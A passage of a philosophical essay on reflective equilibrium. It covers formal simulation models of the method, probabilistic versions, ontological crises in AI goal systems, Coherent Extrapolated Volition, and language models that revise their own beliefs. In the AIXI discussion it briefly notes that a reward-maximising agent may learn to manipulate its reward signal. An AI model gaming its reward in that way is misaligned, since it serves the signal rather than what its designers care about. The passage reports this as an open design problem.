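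Oona could use her confidence to choose because she had a settled view about which of her beliefs to trust. It is less clear that the man can use his to choose between them, since he acquired much of it while he believed in spirits. Levels of confidence also don't settle the matter without a rule for combining them. To simplify an example of Knight's, suppose that one principle fits nine judgments that a person holds weakly, and its rival fits one judgment that she holds with complete confidence. The rival wins by 1 to 0.9 if she counts each weak judgment as a tenth of the firm one, but loses by 1 to 1.8 if she counts each as a fifth.

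Simplicity doesn't settle the question either. Dropping the value leaves him with fewer kinds of duty, because he owes things only to the living. But keeping it lets him say that promises bind us, without adding an exception for promises to people who have since died. Explanatory power also favors different systems, depending on what needs explaining. The first system explains why it would be *true* that he must not break his promise to his grandmother, while the third explains why he *feels* that he must not.

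Even if he agreed on how to measure these qualities, he would need to decide how much each one matters. Suppose he gives each system marks out of ten, for how well it fits his present judgments and for how simple it is:

| Response | Fit | Simplicity | Fit counts 80% | Equal weights | Fit counts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 9 | 4 | **8.0** | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Reinterpret | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
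| Drop | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **8.0** |

Keeping the value comes out best if fit counts for more than 60 per cent, dropping it if fit counts for less than 40 per cent, and reinterpreting it in between. The answer to the dispute about the dead therefore depends on how much weight to give fit, which is also open to dispute.

Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, thinks that beliefs about these weights belong inside the process, where a person can revise them like any others. On his view, she should compare whole systems of belief and choose the one she finds most plausible, even if another is more coherent. This gives the man an answer whenever he finds one system more plausible than the rest. But Schmidt treats plausibility as a basic notion, roughly the degree to which the person takes a system to be true, so two people can apply his rule correctly and choose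 different systems.

The man may also choose weights to suit the answer he wants. If he would like to keep the field, he may persuade himself that fit matters most, and his system will then include a belief about weights that supports the rest of it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä notice a similar problem with accusing someone of an ad hoc revision, one made only to save a favoured view. Whether the revision is ad hoc depends on whether it is otherwise unjustified, and the two sides may disagree about that. They conclude that the method is too permissive to justify beliefs unless it limits adjustments in some principled way.

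One such constraint would extend Daniels's independence requirement to the weights. The man should ask how much he values simplicity when he has nothing to gain, for example when he compares two explanations of a historical event or two principles about debts between strangers. If he normally accepts a few awkward exceptions to preserve a firm judgment, he may make one for the field, but not if he normally finds such exceptions suspicious. This will not always select a single system, partly because he may reasonably want different things from ethical and historical theories, but it stops him from choosing the tie-breaker after seeing which answer it favours.

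If reinterpreting the value and dropping it still seem equally well supported, he can compare what they imply for his decision. On both views, he may give up his great-uncle's grave, but he should find out how much his cousins would mind before he sells. The choice between the views may then make little difference to what he does with the field, though it would affect what he tells his daughter about why the family used to tend the graves.

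## What do computer models of the method show?

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model of the method that a computer can run. They wanted to show that the method is more than a collection of vague metaphors, and to give philosophers a way to test objections to it. The model works in much the same way as the man with the field did when he chose between three ways of thinking about his family's graves. He had to give each one marks for fit and simplicity and decide how much each mark should count.

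### The rules

A topic is a fixed *pool* of N sentences and their negations. An *argument* consists of one or more premises from the pool that entail a conclusion, also from the pool. A set of sentences is *consistent* if someone who accepts it could take a side on all N sentences, accepting each one or its negation, without accepting any argument's premises while rejecting its conclusion.

The reasoner has *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, which correspond to considered judgments, and a *theory*, a set of sentences that serve as her principles. Her commitments cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways that can be found only by using the arguments. Her theory must be consistent. Its *content* is everything that follows from it, meaning every sentence that appears in all the complete, consistent lists containing the theory.

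Three scores measure how good her position is. Each equals 1 − x², so 1 is the best possible, and x depends on the score:

- *Account* compares her commitments with the content of her theory. She gets 1 penalty point for each sentence on which they contradict each other, 1 for each commitment on which the theory is silent, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies and she has no view about. Then x is the total divided by N.
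- *Systematicity* concerns only the theory. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the content. An empty theory scores 0.
- *Faithfulness* compares her commitments with the ones she started with. She gets 1 penalty point for each starting commitment that she has dropped or now denies, and none for new commitments. Again x is the total divided by N.

Because x is squared, one misfit costs little and each further one costs more. The overall score is

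Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Beisbart and colleagues use these weights in their examples but do not claim they are the right ones. They leave open whether the method should fix the weights, whether the weights should vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own.

The reasoner begins with her starting commitments and any theory. She first adopts the theory that gives the highest Z with her commitments held fixed, then the set of commitments that gives the highest Z with that theory held fixed. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random.

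This process must end, because every change raises Z and the pool allows only finitely many positions. She can't go in circles as the woman did over torture and headaches, but she may stop at a position that is not the best. Beisbart and colleagues call the position with the highest possible Z a *global optimum*. If its theory also implies all of her commitments and nothing else, they call the position a *full* equilibrium.

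### The three claims about responsibility

Let R be the claim that people are often responsible, I the incompatibilist principle, and D determinism. These three sentences form the pool, so N = 3. The arguments rule out only the case where all three are true: R and I imply not-D, R and D imply not-I, and I and D imply not-R. The reasoner starts out committed to all three, which the model allows because none is the negation of another.

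She first looks for a theory. No theory can contain all three claims, so one candidate is R and I together. Their content is R, I and not-D, which contradicts one of her commitments, so account is 1 − (1/3)² = 0.889. The theory has two principles and its content has three sentences, so systematicity is also 0.889. She hasn't changed any commitments yet, so faithfulness is 1, and Z is 0.900. R alone would be a simpler theory, but it implies nothing about I or D and would score 0.844. By symmetry, the other two pairs also score 0.900.

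Suppose she picks R and I. She now reconsiders her commitments:

| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, I | R, I, D | 0.889 | 0.889 | 1 | 0.900 |
| R, I | R, I | 0.990 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.924 |
| R, I | R, I, not-D | 1 | 0.889 | 0.889 | **0.928** |

She does best by denying determinism, and she stops there because no other theory improves her score. If she had picked a different pair, she would have denied a different claim and ended with the same score, 0.928. If chance breaks the tie, she rejects determinism one time in three, although scientists are supposed to have established it. Neither the pool nor the arguments record that determinism came from a laboratory and the other two claims did not.

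The rule about ties makes matters worse if she already accepted R and I as her theory before scientists announced the discovery. Her old theory is one of the three that tie for best, so she keeps it and rejects the discovery every time.

The final score is also not the highest available. A reasoner whose theory and only commitment were R would score 0.956, as would one with only I or only D. The reasoner in the table can't get there because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and changing only one of them lowers Z. The higher-scoring position hardly seems ideal, though, since she would have no view on two of the three questions she was asked. A later assessment of the model, in the chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*, points to the likely cause, which is that any theory with a single principle gets the top score for systematicity,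 however little follows from it. In a pool this small, that means someone who started with only R and I, which are perfectly consistent, would end up dropping one of them.

### Making the evidence count for more

One way to give the scientific finding more authority is to weight the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues say this would be straightforward, but they left weights out to keep the number of adjustable quantities low. Suppose that a misfit over D adds two penalty points instead of one, and we divide the penalties by 4 instead of 3. At the first step, a theory that leaves out D scores 0.851, while one that combines D with either R or I scores 0.917. The reasoner always keeps D, denies either R or I, and ends at 0.933.

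However, if the penalty for a misfit over D is three points, she adopts D as her only principle and then drops both R and I without denying either. Stronger evidence for determinism shouldn't leave her with no opinion about responsibility, but it does here because of the same flaw in the systematicity score.

Another way is to treat determinism as settled and build it into the arguments. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the arguments may include those that are valid only given the relevant background theories. D then leaves the pool, and the remaining arguments are that R implies not-I and that I implies not-R. The reasoner starts with R and I and ends with either R and not-I or I and not-R. Both positions score 0.975, and both are full equilibria. But whoever sets up the model has decided in advance that the finding is beyond question.

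We can also include the evidence itself by adding two experimental results to the pool, having D imply both, and having the reasoner accept them from the start. A theory of R and I now scores only 0.813 at the first step because it doesn't account for the results, while D with either R or I scores 0.964. She keeps determinism without any special weights because it explains other things she believes. This is closer to how findings gain authority in science. But determinism hardly entails the result of any particular experiment, and the model includes only entailment. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one could reinterpret the arguments to include inductive ones, but leave this to future work.

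| What we add | What she gives up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any one of the three, or always D if R and I were already her theory |
| D counts double | R or I |
| D counts triple | Both R and I, without denying them |
| D is part of the background | R or I |
| D implies two accepted results | R or I |

None of these changes gives her a reason to prefer R to I, or I to R. She would need more sentences for that, such as judgments about which excuses we accept, and arguments connecting those judgments with the two claims.

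### An isolated belief can disappear

Beisbart and colleagues ran their examples with seven sentences, s1 to s7. Sentence s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. In one example, the reasoner starts with only s3 to s7 as commitments. She adopts s2 and s3 as principles and gives up s4 to bring her commitments into line. She then drops s3 as a principle, because the theory is simpler without it, and finally as a commitment too.

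She gave up s3 because it didn't follow from her remaining principle, although nothing contradicted it. At the last step, better account raised Z by about 0.007 and lower faithfulness reduced it by about 0.006. Under these weights, the man who stopped believing in spirits would probably lose his conviction that he has a duty to tend the graves in the same way, even if he never found a reason against it, because he has lost the beliefs that connected it with everything else. Elgin's presumption in favour of existing commitments would protect such a conviction better.

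Beisbart and colleagues also tried 500 random sets of starting commitments with the same seven sentences. In 95 per cent of cases the reasoner reached a global optimum, and 75 per cent of these were full equilibria. When they kept their four examples and varied the weights at random in 500 runs, the figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent.

### Do simulated reasoners agree?

Convergence between different people is harder to test by hand. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments, and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. The sentences had logical connections but no meaning. He looked only at full equilibria, so he used weights with which reasoners often reached them (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness).

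Of the 26,000 reasoners, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium. Most of these (10,440, or about 77 per cent) could reach only one. In 2,444 topics both reasoners had a single possible equilibrium, but it was the same one in only 648 of those topics, about 27 per cent.

Freivogel then looked at weaker kinds of agreement. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Reflection made 27 per cent of the incompatible pairs compatible and 17 per cent of the compatible pairs incompatible. Individual commitments also became slightly more similar on average.

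The rise in compatibility overstates how much the reasoners came to agree. Under Freivogel's definition, if one reasoner's starting commitments contradict one another, the pair is incompatible whatever the other believes. Some of the improvement therefore comes from reasoners resolving their own contradictions. Both reasoners also use the same arguments and weights, while the two heirs who disagreed about promises to the dying might not agree about either.

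In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each. In a typical topic, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. He argues that this answers the complaint that the method can justify anything. His reply works for whole systems of belief but not for single claims, because in all 30 topics every sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. Freivogel thinks this isn't a serious problem, because people who discovered such large differences would have reason to go on reflecting. The reasoners in his simulations never interact, so he could not test whether reflecting on their differences would bring them closer together.

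The weights made a large difference:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, before and after | Different equilibria in a typical topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, then 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, then 31% | 22 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, then 23% | 55 |

Freivogel concludes that the search for systematic theories is what brings people together, and that critics have underestimated it. That seems right about the model. But two people who both prefer simple theories may converge because few simple theories are available, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the theory is true. Many of Freivogel's pairs also stayed apart, which is consistent with the much more pessimistic result of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model of a community.

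Whether the conservatism objection holds also depends on the weights. Freivogel's research poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the model with two deliberately conservative ways of revising beliefs. In one, a person finds the fewest principles that imply what she already believes and accepts exactly what follows from them. In the other, she keeps all her beliefs if they are consistent and gives up one at random if they are not. Freivogel ran 11,250 set-ups with two sets of weights. The model did worse than these procedures with one set and better with the other, both in how far reasoners moved from their starting point and in how often they kept contradictions. He concludes that the method is not too conservative if account and systematicity get most of the weight. A critic could reply that nobody has shown that people should weight them that way.

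### How much depends on the details

Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model more thoroughly in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They noticed that nobody had given a reason for squaring x, so they tried a *linear* variant in which each score is 1 − x. They also tried *piecemeal* variants in which the reasoner can change her mind about only one sentence at each step, which is closer to how real people reason. With the original model, this gives four variants. They ran each on topics of six to nine sentences, with 50 sets of arguments for each size, 20 starting points and 36 sets of weights, for a total of 576,000 set-ups.

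| Variant | Final positions that are global optima | Global optima that some run reached | Final positions that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Original, piecemeal | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear, piecemeal | 45% | 14% | 20% |

Simulated reasoners usually find one of the best positions if they can consider every alternative, but not if they proceed piecemeal. Full equilibria are rare in all four variants. These results are averages over all 36 sets of weights, many of which nobody would recommend. For some weights, the piecemeal reasoners do as well as the others.

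The unexplained choice of formulas changes the result of the worked example. If the three scores are linear and the weights stay the same, a reasoner who starts with R, I and D keeps one claim instead of two. She adopts it as her theory and drops the others, reaching an overall score of 0.933. Under the linear formulas, keeping a second claim is no longer worth the loss in simplicity.

Freivogel and Cacean also proved that in the linear variants, a reasoner never gives up a starting commitment if faithfulness has more weight than account. She would keep accepting all three claims about responsibility even though they contradict one another. If account has more weight, her final theory always implies exactly what she believes. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether she keeps all her starting commitments or gives up those her theory doesn't imply.

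The chapter *Summary* names no best variant, because each does well in some conditions and badly in others. Of several replacements tested for the flawed systematicity score, the best met five of the six requirements set for them. The chapter also warns against extending the results to realistic topics. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's later article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so a reasoner who considered every option would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. Only piecemeal reasoners could cope with topics of that size, and they reached global optima less often as the number of sentences grew.

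### Agreeing on part of the answer

People with different equilibria may still agree about what to do together. In one form of this agreement, which Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, citizens hold different moral or religious doctrines, but each has their own moral reasons to accept the same political conception of justice. Each citizen's whole system of belief is in reflective equilibrium, so the consensus is more than a compromise. Richard Lohse used the model to look for conditions under which such a consensus is possible or even likely, according to the research project's page, *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (not Knight's paper of the same title).

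To illustrate this, we can add a sentence H, that prisons must be humane, to the example with determinism in the background, and suppose that R and I each imply it. Someone who believes in responsibility might argue that the state owes respect to responsible people, while an incompatibilist might argue that nobody deserves to suffer. One reasoner ends with R, not-I and H, and the other with I, not-R and H. Both positions are full equilibria. The two will never agree about whether criminals are responsible, but they can support the same prison reform without either having compromised.

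This depends on both claims implying H. If only one did, the other reasoner would have no need to accept H. So whether a discovery such as determinism divides a society may depend less on how many citizens change their minds about responsibility than on how many of their practical rules they can support from either view of it.

### Equilibrium with probabilities

In all these models, a reasoner accepts a sentence, rejects it or has no view. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén starts instead from *credences*, or degrees of belief, in *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024). On his account, a person is in reflective equilibrium if she accepts, or is prepared to accept, exactly what follows from the theory that her credences make more probable than any other, among theories that are as comprehensive as possible. Dellsén shows that the claims she accepts must then be consistent and include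 everything they logically imply. He also thinks this explains why philosophers judge theories as wholes rather than one piece at a time.

A comprehensive theory takes a position on each of the three claims, and seven such theories are consistent. If the woman who was 95 per cent confident of responsibility and 80 per cent confident of incompatibilism gives determinism 10 per cent, we can calculate her confidence in each consistent theory. We treat the three figures as independent, rule out the combination in which all three claims are true, and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100 per cent.

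She responds to new evidence by updating her credences. Suppose scientists obtain a result that is ten times as likely if determinism is true as if it is false. She multiplies the probability of each theory that includes determinism by ten and rescales again. The last column shows what happens if the result is a hundred times as likely.

| Theory | Before | Ten times as likely | A hundred times as likely |
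|---|---|---|---|
| R, I, not-D | **74%** | **60%** | 21% |
| R, not-I, D | 2% | 17% | **58%** |
| R, not-I, not-D | 19% | 15% | 5% |
| not-R, I, D | 0.4% | 4% | 12% |
| The other three together | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Weak evidence changes her credences but not what she accepts. Once the evidence is more than 36 times as likely under determinism as under indeterminism, she accepts determinism and gives up incompatibilism at the same time. As in the earlier calculation, she gives up whichever of the two claims she was less sure of. This is much better than a model in which she may reject a finding by chance. A debunking explanation could be added in the same way, as it was in the case of pushing the stranger.

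The approach has a drawback. At 37 times, she accepts a theory to which she gives a probability of only 39 per cent, because no rival does better. She even accepts determinism, though she thinks it very slightly more likely to be false than true. Someone who wants to believe only what is probable would accept less. The account also takes her credences as given, but much of the work that Rawls and Daniels described consists in working out how probable she finds each comprehensive theory. If her credence in responsibility is 95 per cent only because she has never questioned it, the calculation will still favour keeping that belief.

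### What the models leave out

Beisbart and colleagues describe their model as one of narrow reflective equilibrium. It has no separate place for background theories. One can build them into the arguments or add a fixed theory that the reasoner must not contradict, but either way she cannot revise them. Daniels, however, expected background theories, such as a theory of persons, to change in the course of reflection. The model also has no counterpart to his independence constraint. In the model, someone who believes in determinism because of physics is committed to the same sentence as Knight's imagined reasoner, who believed in it because of her views about poverty. To tell them apart, the model would need to record where each commitment came from.

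The model also has no step at which the reasoner learns something. The pool, the arguments and the starting commitments are fixed before she begins. To represent a discovery, someone has to stop the process, change one of these and start again, and must also decide what now counts as her starting point. If it is the position she had reached, faithfulness makes it harder to give up the views she formed before the discovery. If it is her original commitments, faithfulness gives no weight to what she has worked out since. Dellsén's version handles new evidence much better because she can update her credences whenever she learns something, but only for theories she has already thought of.

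The greatest difficulty in modeling changes of ontology is that the pool of sentences is fixed. The inquisitor who stops believing in hell can deny every sentence about hell, but he cannot adopt a new idea of grave harm unless the pool already has a sentence that uses it. The same is true of Vargas's revised concept of responsibility. Even if the pool includes such a sentence, the faithfulness score compares sentences one by one. When a reasoner drops the old claim about responsibility, her score falls by the same amount whether she adopts Vargas's replacement or stops believing in responsibility of any kind, although the first change preserves far more of what she cared about. To score the two differently, the model would need a measure of how much of an old idea survives in a new one.

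## Could an AI system use the method to revise its values?

The computer models of reflective equilibrium stall when a discovery requires a concept that nobody put into the pool of sentences. Designers of AI systems face a related problem. They may define a system's goal in terms of objects in its initial model of the world, and the system may later adopt a model that doesn't contain those objects. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can describe many quantum states but cannot tell which are good.

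A designer could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because its senses stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, which the signal only represents, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead.

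### Translating a goal

De Blanc proposes translating an agent's goal from its old model of the world into its new one. In his example, an agent stands in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

The function U gives each state of the old model a value. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one, and gives each new state the value U(φ(state)). The map can send a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the agent then averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

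To find φ, he asks that each model be able to imitate the other. For every action x, a model has a table Tˣ with the chances of moving from each state to each other state. It also has a table A with the chances of each observation in each state. Write 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one, and φ⁻¹ for a map in the opposite direction. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

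where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For the first term, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what action x will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with what the new model predicts directly.

De Blanc's program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. Like the reasoners in the last section, it sometimes stops at a solution that is not the best, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The last column of the table adds a second goal for comparison, in which each step to the right adds one point.

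| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old one | Value if only the right end counts | Value if every step right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. In a post about the paper, Thomas Colthurst (2013) raises the worry that translated values may jump. If ten places in the new model correspond to one in the old, the value stays the same for nine steps and then changes at the tenth. A reply points out that φ uses probabilities, which can shift gradually from one old place to the next, as they do for the third place here.

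De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. The method has a more serious limitation when an agent finds out that something it cared about doesn't exist, as the inquisitor does. In his old model, people who die after hearing heresy go to hell, and everyone else goes to heaven. In his new model, people simply die, though the model still records who had heard heresy. The two models have the same structure, with different labels on two of the states. De Blanc requires that labels make no difference, and that the map φ between models with the same structure match their states one to one. So φ sends "dead, having heard heresy" to "in hell", and the translated goal requires the inquisitor to go on silencing preachers.

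A person seeking wide reflective equilibrium would ask why hell had mattered to him. If he feared it because people suffer there, he would conclude that nobody suffers there after all and that he has no reason to persecute anyone. De Blanc's agent has no step for reconsidering its goal. It transfers the goal to whatever in the new model plays the part that the old object played. That is sensible when the goal concerns the end of a corridor, but not when it concerns hell.

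### The human case

De Blanc ends by noting that people face ontological crises too and suggests finding out how they deal with them. The computer engineer Wei Dai took this up in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around the house. A prankster replaces its everyday picture of the world with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins but its new model contains only particles.

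Dai thinks that people are in a similar position but have avoided the crash. In daily life we treat ourselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic kinds of thing, and we treat pain as a label attached to a person, though physics contains no such labels. We have learned physics without translating our values into it, because we keep the everyday model and use physics only where it improves a prediction. Dai calls this clever, since nobody has had to decide exactly which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubts that it will keep working if one day there are many copies of the same person, or minds that merge.

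Dai allows that there may be no good translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and so would accept only a principled translation, but evolution may have put our everyday model together too haphazardly for one to exist. He thinks nihilism might then be a legitimate response. Someone using wide reflective equilibrium could be less pessimistic, because she does not need a single rule that converts every value. She can keep her considered judgments about pain and leave open what pain consists of until a finding about brains bears on a particular case, such as whether crabs feel pain.

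Dai also denies that losing one's faith in God is a severe ontological crisis. Someone who stops believing in gods still believes in himself, other people and matter, and can think of his new model as the old one with the number of gods set to zero. If the inquisitor applied this to hell, the number of the damned would be zero whatever he did, and his goal would give him no reason to persecute. De Blanc's map leads to the opposite conclusion about the same discovery. One commenter thought Dai had the difficulty backwards, and that finding out something is not real is much harder to deal with than finding out it is not fundamental.

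Another commenter noticed an effect that a translation of goals would miss. Suppose someone has always ranked avoiding God's displeasure above every other concern. Even a tiny chance of displeasing God settled his decisions, so he hardly needed to weigh his other concerns against each other. When he stops believing in God, he has to base every decision on those other concerns, which requires new judgments that can't be derived from his old values.

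### Predicting what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier suggested giving the task of reflection to the AI. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is mainly of historical interest, proposes that an advanced AI should carry out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should also take into account how people would have influenced one another as they developed, and act only where people's wishes would agree.

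His simplest case is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Harder cases require predicting how Fred would change, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such a prediction can be unsatisfactory:

- *Spread*: the prediction comes out as several different possibilities, because Fred could develop in several ways.
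- *Muddle*: Fred's wishes contradict one another, as when he would resent both having a banana and not having one.
- *Distance*: the predicted wish would be difficult to explain to Fred as he is now.

Spread and muddle correspond roughly to indeterminacy and incoherence. Reflective equilibrium has no counterpart to distance, because the person who reflects takes every step herself. An AI, however, could predict that she would end up with values she now finds incomprehensible. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to require much more certainty and agreement to bring something about based on distant wishes than to prevent something. If the predictions become too chaotic, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer.

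Fred also loses a belief about what exists. He hates Steve and wants to kill him, but he hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred will learn that no such beings exist, but that his wish to be free of hatred will keep growing stronger. Yudkowsky counts this wish as part of what Fred really wants, even though Fred will have lost the belief that came with it. By the same test, the man who has stopped believing in spirits should keep his attachment to the graves if it would grow as he learned more, and give it up if it would fade. The man can't run that test on himself in advance, and the AI would need a very accurate model of his mind to run it for him.

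A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends it only for people who are extremely confident that they can direct an AI at complicated targets. The AI in this proposal predicts where human reflection would lead, rather than reflecting on values of its own.

### Language models that revise their own answers

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson 2022) comes closer to an AI that uses the method on itself. Gregor Betz, who also helped build the formal model with the scores for account, systematicity and faithfulness, worked here with Kyle Richardson on *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. They treat a model's tendency to classify a sentence as true as its belief in that sentence.

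The beliefs of AI models are often inconsistent. One model's answers placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Another model, built to make moral judgments, labeled it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog can survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat can survive, and equally wrong to let both die.

Betz and Richardson suspected that this can happen even if no author of the training text is inconsistent. Suppose that three authors rank three items as follows:

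- Author 1: A above B above C.
- Author 2: B above C above A.
- Author 3: C above A above B.

Two of the three authors rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. A model that accepts the majority view on each pair ends up with a circular ranking, although each author's ranking is consistent. Theorists of collective decisions call this a discursive dilemma.

One test of the idea simulated groups of authors with consistent beliefs about how to order some items, and had them write argumentative texts in a very simple artificial language. New language models were then trained on these texts. The models' degrees of belief roughly followed the share of authors who held each belief, and their inconsistencies were about as frequent and severe as those in the group's combined opinions.

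They then had each model train itself:

1. The model receives a few sentences that it tends to consider true.
2. It writes texts that are supposed to draw out what follows from them.
3. It trains on those texts, and the process starts again with other sentences.

For comparison, Betz and Richardson ran the same loop with texts taken from the original authors. Training on its own texts made a model's beliefs substantially more consistent and corrected its initial overconfidence. The models' beliefs also stabilized, and models that started out more coherent changed less. Some of the generated texts contained sentences that the model disbelieved when it wrote them, which Betz and Richardson take as a sign that it was revising its beliefs by reasoning.

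The models had no new information, so the experiment shows how reflection might remove contradictions but not how a model would respond to a discovery. The beliefs were also only about the order of some items. In the example of the three authors above, a model can restore consistency by rejecting any one of the three majority beliefs, and the votes give it no reason to reject one rather than another. If the beliefs were moral, that choice would matter a lot.

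In a follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) again trained language models on synthetic texts. They found that self-training led to degrees of belief that conform to the laws of probability and logic, and they argue that such models can also revise these degrees of belief rationally given new evidence. If that holds for models trained on ordinary language, a model could take in a surprising experimental result much as Dellsén's ideal reasoner does, though it would still need values that the result bears on.

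### Coherence as probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, work with ordinary language models and present their theory partly as a formal account of reflective equilibrium. They start with a list of questions and one answer to each. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the answers. The coherence of the whole set is

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

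The probabilities come from what the theory calls the *prior*, a language model trained on a large body of text. In effect, χ is the logarithm of the probability that the prior gives to all the answers together. It is never above zero. The closer it is to zero, the more coherent the answers are, and the more briefly one could describe them to someone who already had the prior.

In their example, 30 per cent of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest never have it, and they divide equally among the four combinations of mustard and ketchup, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries, with 17.5 per cent choosing each. Mayonnaise is therefore the less popular answer for each food taken separately, at 30 per cent against 35 per cent for mustard or ketchup. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so it has the highest coherence (−1.74, against −2.51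 for each of the others). Choosing mustard for one food and ketchup for the other is not contradictory, but coherence in this sense is higher for answers that tend to occur together, whether or not one is a reason for another.

No one can compare every possible combination of answers to a long list of questions, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique called Gibbs sampling:

1. Begin with some answer to every question.
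2. Pick one question at random.
3. Show the prior all the other answers and have it produce a new answer to this question.
4. Replace the old answer and return to step 2.

In step 3, a setting called β controls how strongly the sampler prefers probable answers. After enough rounds, it visits each set of answers with a frequency proportional to 2^(βχ). With β = 1, it would visit mayonnaise on both 1.7 times as often as any one of the four rival combinations, and with β = 4 about 8.6 times as often. By then, the starting answers and the order of the questions make no difference. Because the sampler keeps returning to every question, it would avoid the problem of the woman who lost her judgment about the historic house because she considered it first. But this may take a very large number of rounds, especially if β is high. The result also assumes that the order in which the prior reads the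 answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true of real language models.

The definition gives an answer to the charge that a coherent set of fictions would count as justified. A related method, internal coherence maximisation, scores each answer by how well *all* the others predict it. Suppose only one person in a thousand had mayonnaise on both, and everyone who had it on one also had it on the other. Each answer would predict the other with certainty, so the combination would get the highest possible score. Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, its coherence would be only about −10, because the first answer has to be credible without help from the second. They mention that philosophers have worried about the same circularity. Like Beisbart and Brun, they require some initial credibility, which their measure takes from the prior.

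### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues also prove a result about accuracy, for a model that has N correctly labelled answers and many questions without labels. It chooses the set of answers that does best on the labelled questions after a penalty, which is larger the less probable the set is under the prior P. Let Q be any probability distribution over sets of answers, used for comparison, and let δ be the chance that the guarantee fails. Then with probability 1 − δ,

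accuracy ≥ (average accuracy under Q) − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) + √((2 + o(1)) / (N log₂(1/δ))) × (H(Q) − KL(Q‖P)).

H(Q) measures how spread out Q is, KL(Q‖P) measures how far the prior P is from Q, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero. Only KL(Q‖P) depends on the prior. If Q is the distribution that produced the correct answers, the guarantee is strongest when P is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a very large amount of text is the best available prior.

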